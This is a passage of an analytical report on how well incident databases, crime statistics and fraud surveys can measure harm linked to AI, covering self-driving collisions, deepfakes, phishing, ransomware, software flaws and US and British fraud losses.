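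The OECD warns that information in the monitor does not represent its official views, but the entries still add to the monitor's totals. Those totals count a year of attacks on thousands of organisations as one incident, the same as a single deepfake. As with crime waves created by news coverage, there is also a risk of false confirmation, because a later report can cite the growing number of incidents as independent support for the security companies' claims.

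In a similar case in early 2026, the AIID's blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud was taking place "on an industrial scale", and attributed this to a study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents this sequence as a warning. Sean McGregor, who introduced the database in a 2021 paper, is a co-author, so the criticism comes from people close to the project.

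### A test against mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether these databases can reveal trends. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. The collision reports provide a count that doesn't depend on journalists, and the mileage provides the denominator for a collision rate.

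Abraham and colleagues took 75 vehicle incidents, covered by 565 media reports, from the AIID for July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no such incidents in 57% of months and at most four in any month. California received 793 collision reports, with as many as 22 in a month. The two series overlapped from January 2019 to February 2025. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so some of their figures may need correcting.

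The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so either series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Reporting delays don't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months never raised it above 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. Fixed rules assigned the phase from the month's level and recent trend. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Given how often each source produced each phase, chance would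 yield 9.7% agreement:

**kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062**

For comparison, the main language model that Allmendinger and colleagues used to classify incidents reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder.

The headline figure somewhat understates how well the two sources agree, though agreement is still poor. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which automatically put those months in the first phase. California had collisions in every month, so the sources could never match in those 46. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance.

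Small numbers also limit the correlation. If collisions averaged 11 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and a database captured a random 6% of them, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.36, even though the sample is unbiased. A database that records less than one incident a month can't track monthly changes well.

Sparse data can't fully explain why the AIID did not show a fall in reported robotaxi collisions. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AIID's average for vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst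 of media coverage.

The direction of the long-term trend depended on the method. Over the full period, one regression model showed incidents rising by 44% every 37 months, while a straight-line fit showed no significant change. Counting by report date instead of incident date had shown a decline.

Dividing incidents by miles driven gave a more encouraging result, but the evidence for it is weak. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years, which is large compared with the average. The p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues take the result to suggest that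 growing deployment, not growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that, but also with no change in the rate. The rate is also flawed because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

### A deepfake series without a denominator

There is no count of deepfakes comparable to California's count of miles driven, so for their second case Abraham and colleagues had to build a substitute. They analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, in four steps.

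1. They counted the stars that users had given to eight open-source deepfake and voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star works like a bookmark. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools becoming obsolete. The total stood in for exposure.
2. They fitted a regression model that predicted each month's incidents from this index, from Google searches for "deepfake" and from a curved time trend. The model allowed for overdispersion, which means that the counts vary more than independent random events would.
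3. They compared the actual count with the prediction on a logarithmic scale, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.
4. An algorithm divided the resulting series at the points where its average level changed.

The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series changed earlier, in March 2022, and then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake harm had moved from dormant to endemic in a single step and had not fallen back. They linked the date of this shift to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

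Roop and FaceFusion can't have caused a change in March 2022 because they were released in 2023, though they may have contributed to that year's surge. The *Roop* page in the software directory ecosyste.ms says the tool's GitHub repository was created on 28 May 2023, 14 months after the supposed break. A review of deepfake software, *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), dates FaceFusion to 20 August 2023. Abraham and colleagues' own appendix describes Roop as the tool that triggered a viral explosion in 2023.

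The date of the break is also fragile. When the researchers re-ran the analysis with star half-lives of 6 and 12 months, the main break came in February 2022. With 24 months, the value used in the main analysis, it came in September 2021. A more sensitive setting of the algorithm divided the series into five periods, and none of them began in March 2022:

| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted level (standard deviations) | Phase under the six-phase rules |
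|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2017 – Jun 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 | No evidenced occurrence |
| Jul 2020 – Sep 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 | No evidenced occurrence |
| Oct 2021 – Dec 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 | Rare and mitigated |
| Jan 2023 – Jan 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 | Rare and mitigated |

On this division, most of 2022 was no worse than 2017–2020, and the large change came in January 2023, as it did in the raw counts. In the last row, the months with the most incidents get the label "rare and mitigated" because GitHub stars had grown even faster than incidents. As with a rate per synthetic file, the denominator removes the effect in question. Stars are also a poor measure of use, since a programmer can star a tool without running it, and a scammer can use a commercial website without visiting GitHub.

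The labels also changed with the scheme. Abraham and colleagues used three simplified phases for the main analysis and labelled the period since March 2022 "endemic and unmitigated". Under their original six phases, the same months with the same numbers were "endemic and mitigated". They preferred the harsher label because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. That may be a fair judgement about policy, but it means the label reflects the researchers' opinion and can't be used as evidence for that opinion.

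Abraham and colleagues reply that the two-stage pattern, low before 2022 and higher afterwards, held under nearly every setting they tried. That is true, but the pattern is a modest finding because the adjusted series is standardised to average zero over the whole period, so a low stretch early on guarantees a high one later. The early stretch is also uncertain. Most months before 2022 had no incidents, and zero has no logarithm, so the result depends on the number substituted for it.

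The adjustment for media attention may not help much either. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Searches also rise when deepfakes become more common, so adjusting for them may subtract some real harm from the count.

The analysis's estimates of policy effects are even weaker because there were so few early incidents. It credits a TikTok policy change in August 2020 with a significant reduction in risk, based on the three months before and after, when the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every four months. The same method shows a significant increase in risk after Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection. Three standard models used the data to predict 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year, so the series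 is compatible with a decline, a plateau or further growth.

### What expert judgement can add

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of specialists declare which phase a type of incident is in, using the databases as one source among several. Public health agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete but governments still had to act. Specialists also know things that incident counts don't show, such as which companies operate where and whether any regulator could order a recall.

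To illustrate this, the researchers read the AIID's vehicle reports, removed Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car, and looked for changes in which companies' cars were driving where. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The collision reports cover only the last two, and their nearest breaks are in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is loose. The test was also not blind, because the same paper analyses the collision data. The turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that these are not changes in how dangerous each car was.

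The misdated deepfake tools show the main weakness of expert judgement, which is that a knowledgeable person who sees a break in a chart can usually think of something that happened around that time. A panel would be more convincing if its members committed to a date and a cause before seeing the chart, or if one group proposed explanations and another checked them.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more disciplined procedure. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period, and then estimates harm and exposure separately. For voice-cloning fraud, the analyst might estimate exposure by combining census figures with surveys of how many people receive scam calls. If there are no direct measurements or proxies, specialists supply a range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the specialists can't agree, the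 analyst declines to give a trend. Many claims about AI-enabled crime would probably have this outcome.

### What the databases can support

A single well-documented entry can establish that a type of incident has happened. For example, it can show that criminals used a cloned voice to authorise a payment, how they obtained the recording and which check failed. A company can use those details to test its own procedures. Someone who believes an attack is unprecedented can search for earlier cases, but finding none is weak evidence because so many events never reach a database.

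Verified entries also give a minimum for the number of incidents. If a database contains 40 confirmed cases of some fraud in a year, there were at least 40. The cases have to be checked because an entry may describe an allegation, a safety test or a press release. Comparing minimums from two years doesn't establish a trend. If there were at least 10 cases last year and at least 40 this year, the true number could still have fallen.

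The worst recorded AI incident can become more serious each year just because databases are recording more incidents, since a larger collection tends to contain more extreme cases. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) infer that the worst AI incidents appear to be getting worse, citing a progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. These cases show that severe harm is now alleged, but the growth in recorded incidents could also explain the progression.

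To calculate a rate, analysts need an exposure figure collected alongside the incidents, and news reports almost never include one. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private information from their policyholders. Unlike news monitors, insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they could divide the number of claims by the number of customers who might have made one. They would still miss uninsured victims and unclaimed losses.

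## How much cybercrime was there before AI tools, and how has it moved since?

Nobody has a list of everyone exposed to cybercrime, so its rate can't be calculated the way an insurer divides claims by policies. Estimates of its total cost range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. The main academic baselines from before generative AI are two studies by the security engineer Ross Anderson and colleagues, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) and *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Both studies include spending on defences such as spam filters as well as the money criminals took.

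### How GovAI reached $500 billion

GovAI's estimate of about $500 billion a year is a more recent attempt at the same task. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, collected 27 figures, of which seven came directly from published sources and 20 were their own rough calculations from published data. They then built a total from the three sources they trusted most:

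| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and institutions | $726 per UK business × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 | about $180 billion, rounded to $200 billion |
| Individuals | $49 per US adult × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 | about $200 billion |
| Defence | half of about $200 billion in security spending | $100 billion |

The $726 comes from a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack. Of those, 16% had suffered harm from it, losing an average of £8,260 to their worst incident. The factor of 3 accounts for each firm's other incidents, the factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the British figure to the world by GDP.

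The multiplier of 3 is a guess. Firms that noticed any attack had about 20 a year on average, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1, if only the worst incident cost anything, to 20, if every incident cost the same. That range would put the business component between about $60 billion and $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a number near the low end because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its losses.

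The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey that asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of the $49, but only about 1% of respondents had lost money that way, so the answers of roughly a hundred people determine most of a $200 billion estimate. The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and the 0.30 is the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six kinds represent. The report also gives a 2024 value of 14% for that share, which would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion.

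Other methods give an even wider range. Multiplying the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 by 10 for unreported crime, and by 3.8 for the rest of the world, gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of losses instead of 10%, the total would be $70 billion. Three models published by the research organisation RAND in 2018 put total costs at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two calculate what attackers could destroy without accounting for the likelihood of an attack, and the second includes even cornfields among the exposed assets. A 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion is an improvement on that range, though its ends still differ by a factor of ten.

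### Why a 20% rise could pass unseen

OpenAI's safety framework defines catastrophic harm partly as "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. The AI company xAI and California's law SB 53 use a threshold of $1 billion. On GovAI's central estimate, cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, so AI would add $100 billion a year if it raised that damage by 20%, and $1 billion if it raised it by 0.2%.

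A fifth of the $500 billion is spending on defence, so if AI increased only the losses, they would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. "Hundreds of billions", read literally, means at least $200 billion. Company frameworks tend to focus on single catastrophic events, while this damage would be spread over millions of small ones. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this may be a blind spot, since the total harm could be just as large.

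The inputs aren't stable or frequent enough to detect an increase from $500 billion to $600 billion. The American survey dates from a single summer. The British one has cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so the average may depend heavily on whether one giant employer is in the sample. The increase would also lie well inside the interval, but that alone wouldn't hide it, because a method that was wrong by the same proportion every year would still show a 20% rise. Ordinary growth is also large. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, more than the 20% AI effect we would be looking for.

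Counts of particular events are narrower than cost estimates, but several appear every quarter and some began well before ChatGPT.

### Phishing sites

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, uses reports from its members and the public to count web pages that collect passwords by imitating a bank, shop or other trusted organisation. A site counts once even if criminals advertise it through thousands of different links. The figures for 2019–2022 below are from Communications Today's *Phishing attacks continue to shatter records through end of 2022*, and the rest are from APWG's reports.

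| Year | Phishing sites |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 779,200 |
| 2020 | 1,845,814 |
| 2021 | 2,847,773 |
| 2022 | 4,744,699 |
| 2023 | 4,987,809 |
| 2024 | 3.76 million |
| 2025 | 3.8 million |
| First half of 2026 | 2,040,862 |

The count rose sixfold in the three years to 2022, and ChatGPT existed for only the last month of that period. It peaked at 1,624,144 in the first quarter of 2023 and has not returned to that level since. Extrapolating a steep trend can give a worse baseline than assuming no growth. The earlier growth rate, carried forward, would have predicted about 29 million sites in 2025, and AI would appear to have prevented 25 million of them.

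Part of the fall in 2023 happened because phishers lost a source of free web addresses. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024), phishers had used addresses given away by a company called Freenom for 14% of attacks worldwide. Freenom stopped giving them away in January 2023, and phishers had used up their stock by the middle of the year. If the share was still 14% at the peak, the loss of Freenom's addresses would explain about 230,000 of the 624,000-site drop between the first and third quarters.

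APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* probably contains a clerical error that makes phishing appear to nearly double just after ChatGPT came out. It gave 888,585 attacks for the fourth quarter of 2022, while the *4th Quarter 2022* report gave 1,350,037. The next quarter's rise is 83% from the lower figure but 20% from the higher one. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the *1st Quarter 2024* report described 963,994 attacks as the lowest total since the end of 2021.

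The latest increases in phishing are within the normal range. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) recorded 971,181 phishing sites, up 13.8% from 853,244 in the previous quarter. The *4th Quarter 2025* report (2026) shows a larger fall of 21% in 2025, from 1,130,393 in the second quarter to 892,494 in the third. The *2nd Quarter 2026* report (2026) recorded 1,069,681 sites, including 425,808 in June, the highest monthly count since April 2023. But the total for the first half of 2026 was about 4% below the total for the first half of 2025, using the figure of 1,003,924 for the first quarter of 2025 in Adaptive Security's *Phishing Trends 2026*.

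APWG also counts phishing email campaigns by their subject lines, but this series has a serious reporting problem. The count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 45,355 in the fourth and a reported 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of phishing sites rose. APWG explained that mail systems were flagging phishing emails as harmful and blocking people's attempts to forward them to it. This filtering made phishing look rarer. The 35,583 figure may also be wrong, since the monthly figures in the same report add up to 50,745.

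Campaigns then recovered to 83,951 in the second quarter of 2026. More than half came in June, when the number of sites also jumped. Criminals may have been more active that month, but both counts could also have risen because reports started getting through again.

Other trackers show no consistent trend. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which collects reports from several feeds, shows a fall of 17% between the three months to January 2026 and the three months to April, then a rise of 43% in the three months to July. Crane Authentication, which contributes to APWG's reports, saw slightly fewer phishing links in the first quarter of 2026, when APWG's total rose. Crane saw text-message phishing grow by 40% in the following quarter, but a count of websites reported by email could easily miss much of that growth.

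The series therefore shows no sign that AI has multiplied phishing sites, but it does not measure how many people each site deceives. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. If criminals used AI to deceive more people per site, harm could rise while the number of sites stayed flat.

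### Ransomware victims and breach notices

Many ransomware gangs copy a victim's files before encrypting them, and threaten to publish the copy. They name their victims on leak sites, and security companies count the names. These counts measure how many organisations criminals claim to have attacked. Many organisations that paid or recovered quietly never appear, according to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026).

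This means the count can rise because victims have become less willing to pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year and name every one that refuses. If 60% pay, 400 names appear. If 28% pay, the share in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* on the first half of 2026, 720 names appear. The count rises 80% with no additional attacks, and the criminals earn less.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted about 2,600 names in 2021, 2,700 in 2022 and 4,000 in 2023. For 2025, several trackers reported records:

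| Tracker | Period | Names | Reported rise | Implied earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight Cyber | 2025 | 7,458 | 30% on 2024 | about 5,700 |
| GRIT | 2025 | 7,515 | 58% on 2024 | about 4,800 |
| Emsisoft | 2025 | over 8,000 | over 50% on 2023 | about 5,300 |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 6,256 | 45% on first half of 2025 | about 4,300 |

The first two totals, from Williams (2026), *Record ransomware surge as 7,458 victims named in 2025*, and TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*, differ by less than 1%. But one tracker found almost twice as much growth as the other because their 2024 totals differ more. A reported growth rate can therefore depend on the quality of the previous year's figure.

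The measured change also depends on which months are compared. Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware's Record Year* (2026) found that the second half of 2025 was 0.24% below the first. The security company Black Kite found a 60% rise from the first half of its own reporting year to the second, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Black Kite's second half seems to run from October 2025 to March 2026, so its comparison leaves out the busy first months of 2025.

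Quarterly totals from a single tracker avoid some of these problems. Check Point counted 977 named ransomware victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 1,270 in the third. In 2025 it counted 1,607 in the second quarter and 1,592 in the third, which *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* described as a plateau, and then a record 2,416 in the fourth. *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* gave 2,122 for the first quarter of 2026, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record*, reported 2,139 for the second. The total for the first half of 2026 is 4,261, about two thirds of Flashpoint's figure for the same months.

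If attacks were independent events at a constant rate, a quarterly total of 1,592 would typically vary by about 40 (the square root of the count). The next quarter's total was 824 higher. A jump that large means the rate changed or attacks come in clusters, and both are normal for ransomware. A few gangs account for a large share of the names in these totals, so one gang's successful campaign or disappearance can move the total. A jump far too large to be chance may therefore still have nothing to do with AI.

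Counts for individual gangs are especially misleading because attackers can move between gangs. In 2025 the RansomHub gang's leak site went offline. Its partners had been adding about 75 victims' names a month, and many seem to have moved to a rival, Qilin, whose monthly average rose from 35 to almost 70, according to *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*. An article about Qilin alone could have reported that its attacks had nearly doubled. The lists of victims also don't show which attackers used AI, and researchers at MIT Sloan withdrew a 2025 paper that had linked most ransomware to AI.

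Breach notices come from the victims themselves, because laws in many places require an organisation to tell people when it has exposed their personal data. Paying a ransom doesn't normally remove that duty. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, counted about 1,800 data compromises in 2022, and about 3,200 in both 2023 and 2024. The jump came in ChatGPT's first full year, but that was also the year a gang called Clop used one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. A single campaign like this can produce hundreds of notices, which may arrive months after the theft. Changes in notification laws, or in how strictly regulators enforce them, also make the counts harder to compare across years.

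### Flaws that exist, flaws found and flaws exploited

A software flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE, when somebody discovers and registers it. The CVE programme published about 25,000 in 2022, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. A CVE is not an incident, and the count combines changes that have different consequences, though people often cite these numbers as evidence of growing danger.

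The number of software flaws may be growing, because people and AI systems are writing more code. CVE counts can't measure this, since they leave out flaws that nobody has found. The number of CVEs depends on how many people look for flaws, how good their tools are and which flaws they register. In February 2024, for example, Linux kernel developers began issuing their own CVEs and assigned them to a large share of routine bug fixes. That added thousands of CVEs a year without Linux becoming any less secure.

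AI has now also changed how software flaws are found. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had identified thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to CSIS. When such flaws are added to the CVE list, AI will have caused a rise in published vulnerabilities, even though all of them may have been in the software for years. Finding them can reduce harm if the makers fix them before criminals find them too.

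The number of software flaws that attackers exploit is much closer to a count of incidents than the number of published flaws (CVEs). The US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalogue of exploited flaws since November 2021. It added more than 500 in 2022, many of them old, then fewer than 200 in each of 2023 and 2024 and about 245 in 2025. Because those old flaws inflated the 2022 figure, 2023 is the sensible starting point for comparison. From 2023 to 2025, annual additions rose by roughly a third, while published CVEs rose by about two thirds.

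Even this catalogue counts a flaw only once, whether criminals used it against one company or 10,000, and only if somebody detects an attack. Discovery and exploitation also affect each other. CSIS says attackers now start scanning for a flaw within minutes of its publication, often before defenders have finished reading the advisory. If AI raised the number of flaws published in a year from 20,000 to 60,000, attackers might have fewer ways in than before if owners installed the fixes quickly, but 40,000 extra leads if owners were slow. To know which had happened, an analyst would need data on how long systems stay unpatched, which is not in either count.

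CSIS also discusses a widely quoted figure from the security company CrowdStrike, an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. Most of these attacks relied on existing methods. The label describes the attackers rather than individual attacks, so the count could grow when an already active gang starts using a chatbot, or when analysts learn that it does.

### Building a baseline without useful AI

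Since no series shows what would have happened without AI, some researchers construct that world from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one, they estimated yearly damage as a product:

**expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

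To estimate an attack's probability of success, they divided it into steps, such as getting into the network, moving through it and copying files. They started with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 attacker tactics, dropped those that didn't matter for the attack, and assumed the attacker had to succeed at all the rest. They took their values from security companies, government agencies, police and press reports, and had an expert review each model. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems of a given ability.

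Small errors compound here too. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, raising the estimated chance of success at each step from 80% to 85% almost doubles the expected damage, before accounting for AI.

The baseline is meant to describe a world where attackers have no AI, or none that helps them noticeably. In practice, much of the data covers roughly the two or three years before the paper was written. The paper calls this data "somewhat dated" and treats the period as one before attackers had widely adopted AI. It notes that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

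That is reasonable evidence about technical hacking but weaker evidence about fraud and phishing. ChatGPT could write a fluent scam email in late 2022, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't test social engineering (manipulating people). If AI was already helping phishers in 2023, a baseline that uses data from that year will be too high and will understate AI's added effect.

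Using older data would avoid this but introduce a different error, because attackers and defenders also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the end of Freenom's free addresses and the fall in ransom payments show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of attack caused $100 million in damage in 2022 and would have grown by 10% a year without AI, reaching $133 million by 2025. If the actual 2025 figure is $140 million, AI added $7 million, but an analyst using the 2022 baseline would attribute $40 million to it.

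The two errors are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They will also become harder to avoid, because each year the last data from before useful AI become more out of date and new data reflect more of AI's influence. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios, though they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers used language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Because the finding is based on these estimates rather than counts of attacks, it can't show that recorded attacks have increased.

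## How much fraud is there, and how much of it is linked to AI?

Fraud is easier to count than most cybercrime because victims usually notice that their money is gone. Two US agencies publish yearly totals of what victims report, and surveys also cover frauds that victims never reported. Since 2025 the FBI has also labelled complaints that mention AI, so its totals for these and for all complaints cover the same year.

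### Four pictures of American losses

The FBI's complaint centre and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both count reports from victims. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives the FTC's figures for 2025. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked 5,173 adults whether a scammer had tricked them out of money that year. The Federal Reserve asked about fraud in its household survey for 2024. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) and Reg Report's *Inflation, prices remain a top concern in U.S. households, Fed says* (2025) both summarise that survey.

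| Source | What it covers | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Internet crime against people and businesses, 2025 | 1,008,597 complaints | $20.9 billion |
| FTC | Consumer fraud, online or offline, 2025 | 3 million reports | $15.9 billion |
| Gallup | Scams that tricked an adult out of money, 2025 | 15 million victims | $68 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Financial fraud and scams, including card fraud, 2024 | More than one in five adults | $84 billion, excluding credit card fraud |

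The two agencies' totals can't be added, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database. They also cover different things. The FBI's total includes about $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payments. In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO, that US agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate of scams. The FBI's form has no field for marking a complaint as a scam. When the GAO asked for a 2023 scam total, the FBI estimated $10.55 billion, compared with $12.5 billion for all complaints.

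Underreporting accounts for much of the gap between the agencies' figures and Gallup's. Victims in Gallup's survey reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and 10% to the FTC. With 15 million victims, 10% would be 1.5 million reports. The FTC received twice that number, but many people report scams that cost them nothing. In the FTC's 2024 data, 38% of people who reported a fraud had lost money. The same share in 2025 would mean about 1.1 million reports with a loss, which is reasonably close to the 1.5 million estimated from the survey.

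Victims who lose more are also more likely to report, which strongly affects estimates that scale up reported losses. Gallup found that 3% of scams under $125 reached federal authorities, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. The FTC said that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported total, which would mean victims reported only 6% of the money they lost. That rate is plausible for small frauds, but large losses make up most of the total, and if victims report a fifth of those, the right multiplier for them is about five. For older adults alone, the FTC's estimates run from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. A House committee report nevertheless treated the FTC's upper figure of about $196 billion as the likely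 one, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*.

The two surveys differ mainly in what they count as fraud. The Federal Reserve's one in five adults is more than 50 million people, over three times Gallup's number of victims. Gallup told respondents to leave out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless somebody had personally tricked them, so a person whose card number was stolen without being tricked counts as a victim only in the Federal Reserve's survey. The loss estimates are much closer because the Federal Reserve's $84 billion leaves out credit card fraud.

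Commercial surveys can give even higher numbers. A 2022 online Harris Poll for Truecaller, which sells a caller-identification app, implied that 68 million Americans had lost money to phone scams alone in the previous 12 months. That is more than four times Gallup's figure for scams of every kind. Gallup drew its sample from a panel that it recruits mostly by dialling random phone numbers, whereas many online panels consist of volunteers. A sample of volunteers may include too many people who answer carelessly or spend a lot of time online.

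Gallup's survey is the best of these for counting people whom scammers deceived, but its loss estimate is imprecise. It is based on roughly 300 people, whose average loss was $4,371. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Respondents described only the costliest scam in their household, which makes the total too low. They also had no earlier interview to anchor their memories, so they could have remembered older scams as more recent, which would make the total too high. If Gallup repeated the survey and got $85 billion, a rise of 25%, chance could easily explain the difference.

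### British fraud before and after ChatGPT

British data are useful because they include a large repeated survey and a separate count by banks. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 3.7 million frauds in the year to March 2020, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. The 2025 figure is 31% higher than the year before, but about 14% higher than before the pandemic. A report on AI and fraud could therefore describe a surge or a modest rise, depending on its starting year.

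The banks' figures, by contrast, fell for most of this period. UK Finance, their trade association, counts losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make a bank transfer. These losses were £583 million in 2021, £485 million in 2022, £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. In the first half of 2025, they were 12% higher than in the first half of 2024.

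Losses reported to the FBI grew 2.4-fold between 2021 and 2024, while these British losses fell by almost a quarter. The availability of AI can't explain the difference, because criminals could use the same chatbots and voice-cloning tools against both countries, which share a language. Stricter bank checks in Britain may explain some of it. The sources also differ in scope, and the British figures may miss money that victims first moved to their own cryptocurrency accounts. AI could still have increased British losses, but if so, something else more than offset its effect until 2025.

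### What the FBI's AI label covers

The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add descriptors for the tools or payment methods involved. In 2025, complaints with the "AI Related" descriptor made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. Their average loss was $39,946, almost twice the $20,699 average for all complaints.

The average loss is about twice as high in AI-labelled complaints as in all complaints, mostly because the mix of crimes differs. Investment fraud, one of the costliest types at about $118,500 per complaint, accounts for 19% of AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If AI-labelled complaints had the same average loss as other complaints, both for investment fraud and for all other crimes combined, their overall average would still have been about $33,600. The mix therefore explains about two thirds of the gap.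 The remaining third could reflect more persuasive scams, or differences within each crime type.

The breakdown is also inconsistent. The FBI says that a descriptor is available only after someone selects a crime type, but the AI-labelled complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496, not the total of 22,364. The FBI also puts losses involving both AI and cryptocurrency at $659 million in its AI section and $742 million in its cryptocurrency section. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between categories.

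Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. They would still have risen by 20% if every AI-labelled dollar were removed from the 2025 total and the 2024 total were left unchanged. The AI-labelled losses equal 21% of the rise, but this is not the share that AI caused. For AI to have caused that much, there would have to have been no AI-related losses in 2024, and victims would have to have kept all of the money without AI, neither of which is plausible.

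### Why $893 million is neither a floor nor a ceiling

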